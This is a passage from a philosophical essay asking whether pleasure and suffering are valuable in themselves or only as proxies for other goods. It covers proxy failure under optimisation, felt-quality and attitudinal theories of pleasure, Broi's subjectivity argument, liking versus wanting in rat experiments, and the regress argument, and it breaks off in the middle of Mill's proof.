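# Pleasure and suffering as ultimate values or as proxies, and what follows for maximising welfare

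## What does it mean to value pleasure for itself or as a proxy?

Few people dispute that pleasure makes a life better and suffering makes it worse, but philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about why. Hedonists, among them Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself. Plato and Aristotle counted pleasure as one good among several, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), most philosophers who have written on the question have not been hedonists either. Others doubt that pleasure is good in itself at all. On their view, eating, resting and being with friends feel good because food, rest and friendship are good for us, and the feeling matters only as a sign of those goods.

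Anyone trying to make lives go as well as possible needs to know whether pleasure is valuable in itself or as a proxy for something else, because the answer determines what to increase. Felt pleasure is the pleasantness of an experience while someone is having it, whatever its cause or object. Suffering is experience that is unpleasant overall, including distress as well as bodily pain. Welfare, or well-being, is what is ultimately good for an individual.

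### Terminal, instrumental and intrinsic value

Something has terminal value (many philosophers write "final value") if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good because of what it brings about or prevents. Money is the usual example of something with instrumental value. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out, any amount of it would be worthless if nobody ever sold anything. One might say that helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and that meeting their needs is good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually such explanations run out, and one has to say that something is good for its own sake.

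The same thing can have both kinds of value, and one can be positive while the other is negative. The pain of a dog bite is bad in itself, but it may spare the victim worse pain by making her careful around dogs.

Intrinsic value is a stricter notion than terminal value, though many writers use the terms as synonyms. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this confuses the distinction between being good as an end and being good as a means with the distinction between goodness that comes from a thing's own nature alone and goodness that depends on its relations to other things.

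A rare stamp shows the difference. A collector may treasure it without intending to post a letter with it or sell it for a profit, so he seems to value it for its own sake. Yet its value depends on how few copies exist. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley observed in 1965 that the post office could remove that value, without altering the stamp, by printing a few hundred million more. *Stamps and the Labor Theory of Value* (Stearns, 1963) describes a very similar case, in which the United States Post Office set out to flood the market with deliberately misprinted Dag Hammarskjöld stamps to wipe out the value that a few accidental misprints had for collectors.

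Not everyone accepts that the stamp has terminal value. Beardsley declined to say so, apparently because changes outside the stamp can so easily remove its value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, reply that this assumes the point at issue, that only a thing's internal properties can make it good for its own sake. They take Michael Zimmerman's objection more seriously. A stamp is also useful for sending letters, and nobody thinks this makes it good for its own sake, so why should its rarity? They grant that the objection is fair and leave it unanswered. It is also possible that the collector's attachment is merely sentimental. But the distinction doesn't depend on the stamp example, because "good for its own sake" and "good by its own nature alone" mean different things, even if it turns out that nothing has one kind of value without the other.

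Someone can value pleasure for its own sake without thinking it has intrinsic value. A woman may want an evening's enjoyment for its own sake but think it good only if her friends are really there. On her view, the enjoyment has terminal value but not intrinsic value, because its goodness depends on something outside the feeling. Korsgaard pointed out that if we merge the contrast between ends and means with the one between intrinsic and extrinsic value, anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant looks like a mere means to pleasure. Yet a walk may be worth taking for its own sake only when it does not bore the walker. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen note that the chain of questions, if it proves anything, proves only that some things have terminal value, not that anything has intrinsic value.

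### Three claims behind the word "proxy"

A proxy is something people pursue or measure because it tracks what matters, though it can fail to do so. The remark that pleasure is "only a proxy" can mean two different things. Hedonists claim the reverse, that other things are proxies for pleasure.

One claim is that pleasure is a signal. In fruit and honey, sweetness indicates sugar, which supplies energy, so an animal that likes sweet things will tend to feed itself well even though it knows nothing about calories. Pleasure in general may similarly indicate that something is going well for the creature that feels it. This claim leaves open whether pleasure is worth having, since a person can know exactly why humans like sugar and still enjoy the taste for its own sake.

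Another claim is that pleasure is a usable proxy for what matters only as long as the two go together. A hungry person who cannot measure calories will usually choose well by picking the sweetest fruit on the tree. But an artificially sweetened drink can be as sweet as syrup and contain almost no energy, so the person who follows taste most closely now does worst. A recent name for this pattern is *proxy failure*. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) illustrates it with schools, where teachers may teach to the test once test scores become the target, and the scores then stop reflecting good education. Calling pleasure a proxy in this sense assumes that something else is the goal, which is a value judgement that facts about what pleasure signals are not enough to establish.

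Hedonists often make the opposite claim, that other goods are stand-ins for pleasure. *Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2013) sets out their reasoning, which is that people easily mistake a very reliable means for an end. If looking at great paintings gives us pleasure every time, we may come to think that looking at them is good in itself, when all the value lies in the pleasure. On this view, the sweetener succeeds because it gives a drinker who wanted the taste all along a better way to get it than counting spoonfuls of sugar.

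A diet drink is a poor substitute for a sugary one if a person wants energy, but an improvement if they want sweetness. Sweetness and sugar usually occur together, so to find out which one a person wants, we have to look at cases where one occurs without the other. The same is true of pleasure and friendship, or pleasure and knowledge.

### Three kinds of hedonism

Several philosophical doctrines are called hedonism. They cover pleasures such as reading a novel or helping a friend, whereas in everyday speech a hedonist is someone who chases sensual pleasure and ignores the consequences. Psychological hedonism is the claim that people desire only pleasure and the avoidance of pain for their own sake. Hedonism about welfare is the claim that pleasure is the only thing that in itself makes a person's life go better for her. Hedonism about value is the claim that pleasure is the only thing that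 in itself makes the world better.

Bentham opened his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by declaring that pain and pleasure govern both what we do and what we ought to do. Epicurus and Mill also moved from claims about motivation to claims about value. Heathwood reconstructs the argument with two premises: a person only ever desires his own pleasure for its own sake, and only what a person desires for its own sake is good for him in itself. It follows that only his own pleasure is good for him in itself.

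Hardly anyone now accepts this argument, including hedonists. People seem to want many things for their own sakes, such as their children's happiness, a victory for their team, or events that will take place after their deaths. Getting what they want usually pleases them, but it does not follow that they wanted it for the pleasure. Joseph Butler and David Hume made this objection in the eighteenth century, using examples such as hunger, the love of fame and the desire for revenge, each of which is a desire for something other than pleasure.

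A defender can reply by separating basic desires, which a person has regardless of what she thinks their objects will bring about, from non-basic ones. On this view, all our basic desires are for our own pleasure, and we want food or fame only because we expect to enjoy them. The soldier who dies for his comrades must then have wanted a joyful afterlife or a moment of feeling heroic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* rightly objects that always being able to tell such a story is no reason to believe it.

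Even if psychological hedonism were true, the argument from motivation would undermine its own conclusion. Its premise that only what a person desires is good for him is a rival theory of welfare, on which pleasure is good because people want it. If they came to want something else, that would be good for them instead. The argument also doesn't establish hedonism about value, because it concerns each person's desire for his *own* pleasure, not whether a stranger's pleasure improves the world. Psychological hedonism and hedonism about value depend little on each other, since Sidgwick rejected the argument from motivation and remained a hedonist.

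Hedonism about welfare does not imply hedonism about value. Benefiting a person normally makes the world better, but perhaps not when the person is a villain who deserves no benefit. W. D. Ross asked his readers to compare two universes with equal totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the second the reverse is true. He thought that few would hesitate to prefer the first. Someone can share this judgement and still believe that pleasure is all that makes a life good for the person living it.

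### Theories of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, and the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) briefly describes each.

- **Hedonist theories** identify welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain. Their appeal is that what is good for me plausibly has to feel good to me, and that it is hard to see how something I never experience could affect how well my life goes.
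- **Desire-based theories** identify welfare with getting what one wants. What counts is that the desire comes true, not that one feels satisfied: a climber wants to have reached the summit, not just to believe that she has. Most versions restrict the desires that count, for instance to those a well-informed person would have.
- **Objective list theories** include goods that can improve a life even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them. Friendship, knowledge, success, health and virtue are typical entries, and pleasure may be on the list too.

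Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience its user likes, is the best-known case on which these theories disagree. In ordinary life they mostly agree. Someone happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well on every plausible theory. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that hedonists and desire theorists both normally think it good for a person to be healthy, although neither values health for itself. But the theories already differ slightly in some ordinary cases. The Happier Lives Institute cites evidence that a high income does more for people's satisfaction with their lives, a rough measure of whether they have what they want overall, than for their mood from moment to moment.

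### Optimisation targets and extreme cases

An optimisation target is the quantity that an agent or policy tries to maximise. It can differ from what the agent thinks is ultimately good. Hedonists have long known that some people enjoy life most when they pursue things other than pleasure for their own sake, so a sensible hedonist might advise them to stop aiming at pleasure. The choice of target matters little while the possible targets rise and fall together, but it matters a great deal once someone maximises one of them.

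Part of the reason is statistical. Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014) starts with the observation that the tallest people are not the best basketball players, even though height helps. If two normally distributed quantities have a correlation of *r*, someone who is *z* standard deviations above average on one will, on average, be only *r* × *z* standard deviations above average on the other. (Lewis gives this formula with R-squared, but the correct multiplier is *r*.) With a correlation of 0.5, a score of +1 on the first goes with an expected +0.5 on the second, and a score of +4 with an expected +2, so the gap widens steadily as scores become more extreme.

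Lewis also gives a toy model in which wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. If ten people are at +4 for intelligence, it would be surprising if one of them were also at +2 for conscientiousness, so most of their totals are fairly near 4. About 500 people are at +3 for intelligence, and several of those will be at +2 for conscientiousness, for a total of 5. The richest person is therefore probably not one of the most intelligent. If welfare depends on felt pleasure and friendship in the same way, the life with the most welfare will seldom be the most pleasant one.

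Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) applies the idea to the concept of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask about meaning. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Two people could learn the word "happy" from such cases and come to weigh life ratings and positive emotion differently. They could still agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and might not discover that they mean different things until someone asks them to compare Costa Rica with Finland.

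A reply, *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, objects that meaning and positive emotion trade off against each other everywhere, because the most meaningful lives are constant struggles against adversity. If so, the two would start to diverge in the middle of the range, not at its extremes. But a perfect trade-off is hard to believe, since the prisoner may well have neither meaning nor positive emotion.

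Lewis's model is about picking the best from what already exists, where the loss from using a proxy is modest. The tallest man, for example, is probably still a decent basketball player. The loss can be much larger when an agent can make new things, because a correlation found in the existing population may not hold for them. The sweetest fruit is usually fairly rich in energy, but the sweetest substances a chemist can synthesise supply almost none in the amounts anyone would use.

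Alexander compares different views of what is valuable to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Passengers can take either the Red Line or the Green Line between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but one line ends in Richmond and the other in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, views that agree in ordinary cases can favour very different outcomes when taken to extremes. Someone who maximises felt pleasure alone might end up favouring hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Alexander remarks that, from a religious point of view, a universe of hedonium would be an abomination rather than a close second best.

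He thinks this is a problem only for people who, like him, believe morality depends on our own conception of it. Anyone who believes there is a fact about what is good can follow the correct account of it to its conclusion. But they would still have to find out which account is correct, and they can't learn that from ordinary cases, where all the accounts agree.

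## Is pleasure good in itself or only because we want it?

When hedonists call pleasure good in itself, they usually have in mind how it feels. But many philosophers think that an experience is a pleasure only because the person having it wants or likes it. If they are right, and if what makes an experience a pleasure also makes it good, then pleasure is good because we want or like it, and anything else we want might be good for the same reason.

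### Felt-quality and attitudinal theories

On a felt-quality theory, an experience is pleasant because of how it feels. If the taste of chocolate is a pleasure for one person, any experience that feels exactly the same is a pleasure for whoever has it. Pallies (2021), in *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, reports that no contemporary philosopher accepts the simplest version, which holds that all pleasures feel exactly alike and differ only in their causes. Ben Bramble holds that pleasant experiences feel different from one another but all contain a distinctive feeling of pleasantness, alongside other sensations such as the taste of beer or the warmth of the sun.

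Other felt-quality theorists treat pleasantness as a "hedonic tone", an aspect of the whole experience rather than an ingredient in it. Shelly Kagan compared it to loudness. A trumpet and a thunderclap sound different, but both are loud, and nobody can hear loudness without hearing some sound. Roger Crisp compares it to colour. Red and blue are two ways of being coloured, and enjoying a joke and enjoying a bath may similarly be two ways of feeling good.

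On an attitudinal theory, an experience is pleasant because of its subject's attitude to it. The pressure and warmth of a massage are pleasures because the person on the table wants to be feeling them. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, develops the most detailed version of this idea, on which a sensation is a pleasure if the person having it wants that very sensation, for its own sake, while she is having it. Each condition excludes a case in which someone wants a sensation but does not enjoy it. Someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working, but she does not want it for its own sake, and it still hurts. An adult may long to taste a sugary cereal he loved as a child, but find it sickly and no longer want the taste once he is eating it. Someone may wish for the smell of roses without realising that she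 is already smelling them, and she gets no pleasure from the smell because her desire is not about that particular sensation.

Heathwood concludes that a sensation is a pleasure at a given moment if and only if its subject wants that sensation to be occurring at that moment, and wants this at that moment for its own sake. He treats unpleasant sensations in the same way, with aversion in place of desire. By "desire" he means being in favour of something. People can want what they already have, although some philosophers object that they can't. For example, a man whose dirty car is standing in the rain can want it to be right where it is.

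Fred Feldman agrees that pleasure depends on an attitude but denies that the attitude is desire. He thinks taking pleasure in something is a distinct attitude that can't be defined in terms of wanting. He imagines a scientist who makes himself dizzy to study dizziness, then gradually loses interest in the research and comes to want the feeling for its own sake. Feldman thinks the feeling might still be unpleasant. Heathwood replies that anyone who really favours a feeling for its own sake must like it, and that to like a feeling is to find it pleasant. He suggests that we resist this because most of us hate being dizzy, but his mother, who finds vindaloo painful, would be wrong to infer that he doesn't enjoy it. This reply is reasonable, but it works only if "favouring" a sensation already means something close to enjoying it, and the closer the two are, the less we learn by explaining enjoyment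 in terms of favouring.

### The heterogeneity problem

The main argument for attitudinal theories is that pleasures do not seem to have any feeling in common. Sidgwick looked for a quality shared by refined and coarse enjoyments, and found only that they were all in some sense desirable. The warmth of a beach is felt all over the body, the salt air is a smell, and solving a puzzle or learning that one's child is happy may involve no bodily sensation at all. Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, concludes that there is no special feeling of "pleasure itself". Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem, and attitudinal theories solve it easily, because people can want things that have nothing else in common.

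Attitudinal theories also explain why pleasure and suffering are opposites. Heathwood points out that sensations do not generally have opposites. Middle C on a piano, for example, is not the opposite of F sharp on a banjo. But wanting something to happen is clearly the opposite of wanting it not to happen. The theories also explain why pleasure matters to everyone who has it. William Alston asked why a mere quality of experience should necessarily be worth seeking, when we can apparently imagine a creature indifferent to it.

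Some felt-quality theorists reply to the heterogeneity problem by reporting that they find the common feeling when they look for it. Ole Martin Moen suggests that eating ice cream, being loved and reading a detective story share "a certain kind of positive buzz". Smuts (2011), in *The feels good theory of pleasure*, argues that the problem is not genuine, partly because we can't remember past pleasures in enough detail to compare them.

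A better reply is that two experiences can share an element that nobody can pick out. The flavour of a strawberry combines taste and smell, but people can't separate them by paying attention, and those who gradually lose their sense of smell often complain first that food has lost its taste. Many untrained listeners can't hear the individual notes in a chord. Cheong (2026) argues that the heterogeneity problem is persuasive mostly because we assume that if pleasures shared a common feeling, we could isolate it as we can a sensation. Without that assumption, our failure to find the feeling is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

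Bramble takes this line further than the evidence allows, suggesting that sunbathing and drinking a cold beer both contain many tiny feelings of pleasure, each almost impossible to notice by itself. In a draft, *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*, Broi objects that this defence relies on claims about attention and consciousness that have no independent support. He thinks people can tell whether an experience is pleasant but can't discover its structure by introspection. Philosophers who try disagree about whether there is a common feeling, so Broi proposes that they look to psychology and neuroscience instead. That seems right, and it makes the heterogeneity problem a poor reason to abandon felt-quality theories.

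### Can pleasure come apart from how an experience feels?

Smuts objects that attitudinal theories reverse our ordinary explanation of why we want things. We say that we want a massage because it is pleasant, but on these theories it is pleasant only because we want to feel it. He also describes weeping through an episode of Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage*, wanting the sad experience while he had it but not finding it at all pleasant. Bramble thinks that pleasure can also occur without the attitude, because we have many faint pleasures, such as those of colour and light, that we don't notice and so can't have an attitude to. This is less convincing, since it isn't obvious that a person must notice an experience to be in favour of it.

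The most serious difficulty is that some experiences seem to be pleasant or unpleasant just because of how they feel. Heathwood himself admits that it can seem incredible that stepping barefoot on a tack hurts only because of our attitude to it. Pallies and Dietz turn this into an argument in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*. Amy spends a delightful day at an amusement park, riding rollercoasters and joking with her friends. Twin Amy's day feels exactly the same to her, down to every sensation, thought and mood. Suppose that the attitude that makes something a pleasure has no feeling of its own and is only, say, a disposition to keep the experience going. Twin Amy might then have the opposite disposition throughout, and the theory would imply that she had a miserable day.

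The reverse case is even harder to accept. Bob has painful haemorrhoids, loses his job, breaks his toe and cries himself to sleep after his girlfriend leaves him. The same theory implies that someone whose day felt exactly like Bob's, including the despair, could have had a wonderful time. An attitudinal theorist might reply that one person loves the taste of beer and another hates it, but the person who hates it probably also feels disgust, so their overall experiences differ.

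An attitudinal theorist can avoid these results by holding that the attitude always comes with its own feeling, so that Amy and Twin Amy could not differ in attitude without feeling different. Pallies and Dietz reply that this brings back the heterogeneity problem, because if a feeling of attraction accompanies every pleasure, pleasures do have a feeling in common. The theorist could answer that there are several such feelings, all very different, which belong together because they all incline us to continue what we are doing. But a felt-quality theorist can say the same about feelings of pleasure. So the attitudinal theorist has to give up either the main argument for preferring her theory or the view that no two people could feel exactly alike while one was happy and the other wretched. Most people will find the second much harder to give up.

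### Mixed theories

Several philosophers have therefore tried to combine the two approaches. Lin (2018), in *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure*, sets out a view on which pleasure involves a favourable attitude that is partly a feeling. The pleasure of eating salted peanuts, for example, consists of the taste and this felt attitude to it. The taste of peanuts is nothing like the warmth of the sun, but on Lin's view each is only part of a pleasure, and the complete pleasures do feel alike. Pallies objects that eating peanuts and lying in the sun are both pleasant but seem to feel nothing alike, and he doesn't see why a common feeling of favouring should be easier to detect than a common feeling of pleasure.

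Derek Parfit held in 1984 that pleasures are experiences we want while we are having them. In *On What Matters* (2011) he replaced wanting with what he called hedonic liking, an attitude to a present sensation that makes having it pleasant. On this view, a pleasure consists of both the sensation and the liking. We may also want to be in this combined state, and Parfit thinks we have reason to, but that desire is not part of the pleasure.

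Pallies prefers to connect feelings and attitudes through a disposition. On one version of his theory, an experience is pleasant for someone if, because of how it feels, she is strongly disposed to want experiences like it for their own sake once she notices she is having one. This account allows for unnoticed pleasures and doesn't require chocolate and music to feel the same. It also fits the ordinary thought that we want the taste of chocolate because of what it is like.

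### The subjectivity argument

If pleasure's value depends on an attitude, it is not intrinsic in the strict sense, because it does not come from the nature of the experience alone. Broi (2026) sets out this reasoning in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*.

1. Pleasure is essentially the object of a wanting attitude, so nothing is a pleasure unless its subject wants it.
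2. Pleasure has no other essential feature that makes it valuable.
3. If both of these claims are true, then whatever value pleasure has depends on the attitude.
4. Therefore, whatever value pleasure has depends on the attitude.

Broi's argument uses "subjective" to mean something like "dependent on a person's attitudes". A friend's value to you is subjective in roughly this way, because a man's wit and kindness are not enough to make him your friend. You must also trust him and feel at ease with him. All experiences are subjective in the different sense that somebody has to have them. Seeing a tree through a window, for example, requires a person who sees it, but she need not have any attitude to it.

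Pleasure could have terminal value even if that value depended on our wanting it. A friend, similarly, is not valuable merely as a means to something else. So even if the argument succeeds, it does not follow that pleasure is a proxy.

But it may mean that pleasure is not the only thing with terminal value. Kagan (1992), in *The Limits of Well-Being*, argues this way from an earlier version of the argument, which takes the first two premises from an attitudinal theory. If being wanted is all that pleasures essentially have in common, only being wanted could explain why pleasure as such is good. But people want many things besides pleasant experiences, and being wanted should make those things good too. Hedonism then turns into a desire-based theory of welfare, on which a mother who wants her son to recover is better off if he does, even if she never finds out.

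This last step is open to question. A hedonist might say that wanting makes a person's experiences good for her, but not events outside her experience. The hedonist would have to explain the difference, but might give the familiar reason that what is good for a person has to make a difference to her life as she experiences it. Heathwood comes close to this position in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*. He takes pleasure to be the subjective satisfaction of desire, which is roughly wanting something to be the case while believing that it is. On this account, the best form of hedonism and the best form of the desire theory are the same theory. The mother benefits when she believes that her son has recovered, but his recovery is not good for her merely because she wants it.

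Parfit and T. M. Scanlon deny that our reasons for acting come from our desires, and they treat pleasure and pain as clear examples of things we have reason to seek or avoid regardless of what we want. They suggest that even when we prefer one flavour of ice cream to another, our reason to choose it comes from the pleasure of eating it. In *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel (2005) argues that neither has given a plausible alternative to the view that such reasons come from desire. If a flavour is pleasant only because the person eating it wants to be tasting it, then a reason that comes from the pleasure also comes from the desire.

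Both uses of the argument rely on an attitudinal theory of pleasure, so a felt-quality theorist can reject them. Broi notes that the mixed theories don't support the argument either. On Lin's view, every pleasure includes a favourable attitude, but that attitude is towards the sensation, and the subject need not have any attitude towards the pleasure as a whole. The same is true of Parfit's view, which combines a sensation and a liking. So neither theory implies that the subject always wants the pleasure itself.

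This answers the critic less fully than it seems to. On both theories, someone who stopped liking the taste of peanuts would no longer get pleasure from it, and a critic could say that the pleasure's value still depended on her attitude. Defenders of intrinsic value need to add that an attitude can be part of what pleasure is without being what makes pleasure good. Perhaps the combined state is good because of how it feels, and the liking contributes only by making it feel that way.

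Sharon Street makes a similar argument about pain. If pain is by definition a sensation that makes its subject want it to stop, or that she takes as a reason to stop it, then its badness depends on how she reacts. If pain is instead a bare sensation that somebody could have without minding, it is unclear why it should be bad for a person who did not mind it. Evolution would explain why nearly all of us do mind, because animals that ignored their injuries tended to die of them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if natural selection had also led us to an independent fact about which sensations are bad. Street concludes that pain is bad because of our attitude to it. Her argument is strongest against someone who treats the feeling and the minding as separate. Bob's case suggests that they are not, because once we have imagined his despair in full detail, we seem to have already settled whether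 he minds it.

### Broi's version of the argument

Broi replaces the attitudinal theory with three assumptions, so that his argument works even if pleasure has a feeling of its own. The first is that pleasure is identical with, or reducible to, a physical state or a functional state (one defined by its causes, effects and structure). The second is that this state is essentially motivational, meaning that it helps determine what the creature is inclined to do. The third is that at least part of this motivation is directed at the pleasure itself. He infers that pleasure is essentially the object of a wanting attitude.

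The assumption about reduction follows from the common view that every mental state is ultimately physical or functional, and there is little reason to make an exception for pleasure. Many hedonists consider it an advantage of their view that pleasure is an ordinary natural phenomenon.

It is also plausible that pleasure usually motivates us. A warm bath gives us some inclination to stay in it. We need not act on that inclination, and a monk who has vowed to avoid pleasure may always suppress it. Broi compares pleasure with an itch, which has a definite feel that reflects the urge to scratch. He adds that pleasure could hardly have evolved if it had never guided animals' behaviour.

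It is less clear that pleasure is *essentially* motivational. If pleasure is a functional state, it is defined partly by what it does, so a state with no tendency to motivate would not be pleasure. But if pleasure is a particular pattern of activity in certain neurons, the same pattern in a brain with different connections might not move the animal to do anything. The evolutionary argument explains why pleasure motivates the animals that exist, but it doesn't show that pleasure must motivate. Broi presents his argument as covering physical and functional reductions equally, but it is considerably stronger for functional ones.

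Evaluativists think that enjoying a dish represents the dish as good, so the motivation is directed primarily at the food rather than at the pleasure itself. Broi replies that when we take a painkiller for a headache, we want to get rid of the headache, not any bodily damage it might represent. The example is persuasive for pain, but ordinary experience of pleasure gives some support to both views, since someone absorbed in a good conversation seems to want the conversation to continue and may not be thinking of her enjoyment at all.

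Some felt-quality theorists might object that a feeling and a motivation are distinct, and that distinct things can always exist apart, a principle that goes back to Hume. Broi answers that the two are not distinct in the relevant sense if the feeling is itself a motivational state. He also considers whether an automatic brain process counts as an attitude, since, unlike many ordinary desires, it requires no concepts and doesn't respond to reasons. He thinks it still belongs to the same general kind as desire, and that we are aware of it because we experience it as the feeling of pleasure.

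This answer has a drawback. In the original argument, the value of a pleasure depends on something like the subject's own verdict on her experience. In Broi's version, it depends on an involuntary push that a newborn baby or a mouse could have. A hedonist may feel able to accept this kind of subjectivity, since no one could make a toothache harmless by deciding to approve of it.

### Liking and wanting in the brain

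Neuroscientists have evidence on whether pleasure and motivation always go together. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and let the rats turn on a brief current by pressing a lever. Rats with electrodes in certain places, especially the septal area, pressed hundreds of times an hour and soon stopped when pressing no longer delivered the current. This shows only that the rats were strongly motivated to get the stimulation, not that they enjoyed it, though many people concluded that the experimenters had found the brain's pleasure centres.

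Kent Berridge and his colleagues looked for a sign of enjoyment that didn't require an animal to work for anything. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. The researchers used a toxin to destroy almost all the dopamine in the parts of the rats' brains that deal with reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but when sugar solution trickled into their mouths they licked their lips as much as before. Mice with a genetic change that raised their dopamine levels went after sweet food more eagerly than normal mice but showed no more signs of liking it. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus could make a rat eat greedily while its reactions to the taste became, if anything, more negative. Berridge calls the two processes "liking" and "wanting", in quotation marks because neither has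 to be conscious.

Broi holds that pleasure always motivates, which leaves room for motivation without pleasure, so the eager mice don't contradict him. They also give little reason to doubt Heathwood's theory, which is about being in favour of a sensation while having it, rather than craving food on the other side of the cage. The experiments do refute the simple idea that we can measure how much an animal enjoys something by how hard it works to get it.

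The rats without dopamine matter more, because they seem to like sugar without wanting it. If they enjoyed the taste but had no motivation towards it at all, pleasure would not be essentially motivational. But licking the lips may be little more than a reflex, and the experiments can't establish that a rat feels anything when it does so. The rats may also have kept a weaker sort of motivation. Licking and swallowing take in more of what is already in the mouth, and an animal could be inclined to do that even after losing all interest in finding food. If lip-licking is a sign of pleasure, the experiments do show that pleasure doesn't require the dopamine-driven "wanting" that sends animals in search of rewards. Any motivation essential to pleasure must then be more modest, such as a tendency to continue the present experience. Broi's definition is broad enough to include that, but such a broad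 definition is also hard to test.

### Does the wanting explain the value?

Even if people want every pleasure they have, its value might come from something else. A burning candle always gives off both heat and light, but when we read by it, we value it for the light. Similarly, a hedonist can accept that pleasure always motivates and hold that it is good because it feels good. This denies the premise that pleasure has no other essential feature that makes it valuable, which Broi supports much less than the claim that pleasure is always wanted. An attitudinal theory implies this premise, because on that theory there is nothing to pleasure beyond its being wanted. Broi's own version does not imply it, because he allows that a motivational state can have many other features and claims only that the feel of pleasure at least partly reflects its motivational role.

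He could strengthen the argument by claiming that the feel of pleasure is just what it is like to be drawn to an experience. Then the hedonist's appeal to the feeling would be an appeal to the motivation. But an itch also has a feel that reflects a strong urge, and a drug user can be powerfully drawn to a drug he no longer enjoys. So there seems to be more to feeling good than feeling drawn, and the hedonist can say that this additional element is what matters.

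Some philosophers think that when we want a pleasure, we want it because it is good, rather than it being good because we want it. Massin, in *On pleasures*, defines a pleasure as a mental episode, directed at some object, that is good for its own sake for the person who has it. On this account, all pleasures have in common that they are good, which answers the heterogeneity problem. But the definition also makes "pleasure is good" true by definition, so anyone who doubted whether a particular enjoyment was worth having could restate the doubt as whether it was really a pleasure.

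Broi suggests saving the intrinsic value of pleasure by denying that pleasure reduces to a physical or functional state. On a non-reductionist view, a pleasant feeling accompanies certain brain states, at least in typical human beings, but is not identical to any of them. Those states might be essentially motivational while the feeling is not, in which case pleasure's value could come from the feeling alone. He admits that it would be odd to say this about pleasure but not about how pain feels or red looks, so anyone who takes this view should probably be a non-reductionist about conscious experience in general. They would also have to accept that the value of pleasure is not part of the natural world as science describes it, which few hedonists would welcome.

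Non-reductionists also face Alston's question. If the feeling of pleasure is one thing and the tendency to want it is another, there could be a creature that felt exactly as we do in our happiest moments and was completely indifferent to the feeling. A non-reductionist who thinks pleasure is good by its own nature has to say that those moments are good for the creature, although it would do nothing to prolong them. Bramble and others accept this, and hold that we have reason to seek pleasure even if we don't care about it. People who find that incredible, and who also can't believe that Bob's day could have been a pleasure, have good reason to think that a feeling of pleasure can't exist without some favourable attitude. They can still deny that the attitude makes the feeling good.

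## What are the arguments that pleasure has value in itself?

Hedonists claim that pleasure is good in itself and suffering bad in itself, and that nothing else is good or bad in itself. Broi (2022), in *Une défense de l'hédonisme axiologique*, notes that the second claim is hard to defend directly, because one would have to examine friendship, knowledge, justice and every other candidate in turn. Many people who reject hedonism agree that pleasure is good, so an argument can show that pleasure is valuable without proving hedonism.

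One simple argument that pleasure has value in itself starts with two imaginary worlds that are exactly alike except that people in one enjoy their lives more. The world with more enjoyment seems better, and only the extra pleasure could make it so. But because friendship and knowledge are the same in both worlds, the comparison doesn't show whether they also have value in themselves.

Some pleasures seem to be exceptions, such as a sadist's enjoyment of his victim's pain. Broi replies that the sadist benefits from this pleasure as much as he would from any other, and that the bad part is the victim's suffering. Broi admits that if the pleasure were greater than the suffering, a hedonist would have to call the whole situation good, which is hard to accept. A critic could say that pleasure is good for its own sake only when its object is not evil. Pleasure would then often have terminal value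 but not intrinsic value.

### The regress argument and Mill's proof

David Hume observed that if you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants to be healthy, he will say illness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a further reason, and he doesn't need one. Aristotle attributes a similar thought to the astronomer Eudoxus, who pointed out that nobody asks what a person is enjoying himself *for*.

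1. When we want something only for what it leads to, there is something further that we want.
2. This series of explanations has to end somewhere.
3. "Because it is pleasant" is a sensible place for it to end.
4. Therefore, we want pleasure for its own sake.

To conclude that pleasure is good, we also have to assume that we are not mistaken in wanting it. In support of this, Bramble (2016) argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* that we hate the feeling of a headache because it is painful, rather than the other way round. If it weren't painful, it is hard to see what there would be to hate about it. The feeling seems to justify the aversion, so the aversion is unlikely to be just an urge we have for no reason.

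The regress argument therefore gives some support to the claim that pleasure is good, but none to the claim that only pleasure is good. People's explanations of why they want something often end with something other than pleasure. A mother whose son went missing in a war may want to know what happened to him, even though she expects the truth to make her miserable, and her only explanation may be that he is her son.

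In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill tried to prove that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, he argued, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Everyone desires their own happiness, so happiness is desirable. Mill then argued that people desire nothing else for its own sake, so nothing else is desirable as an end.

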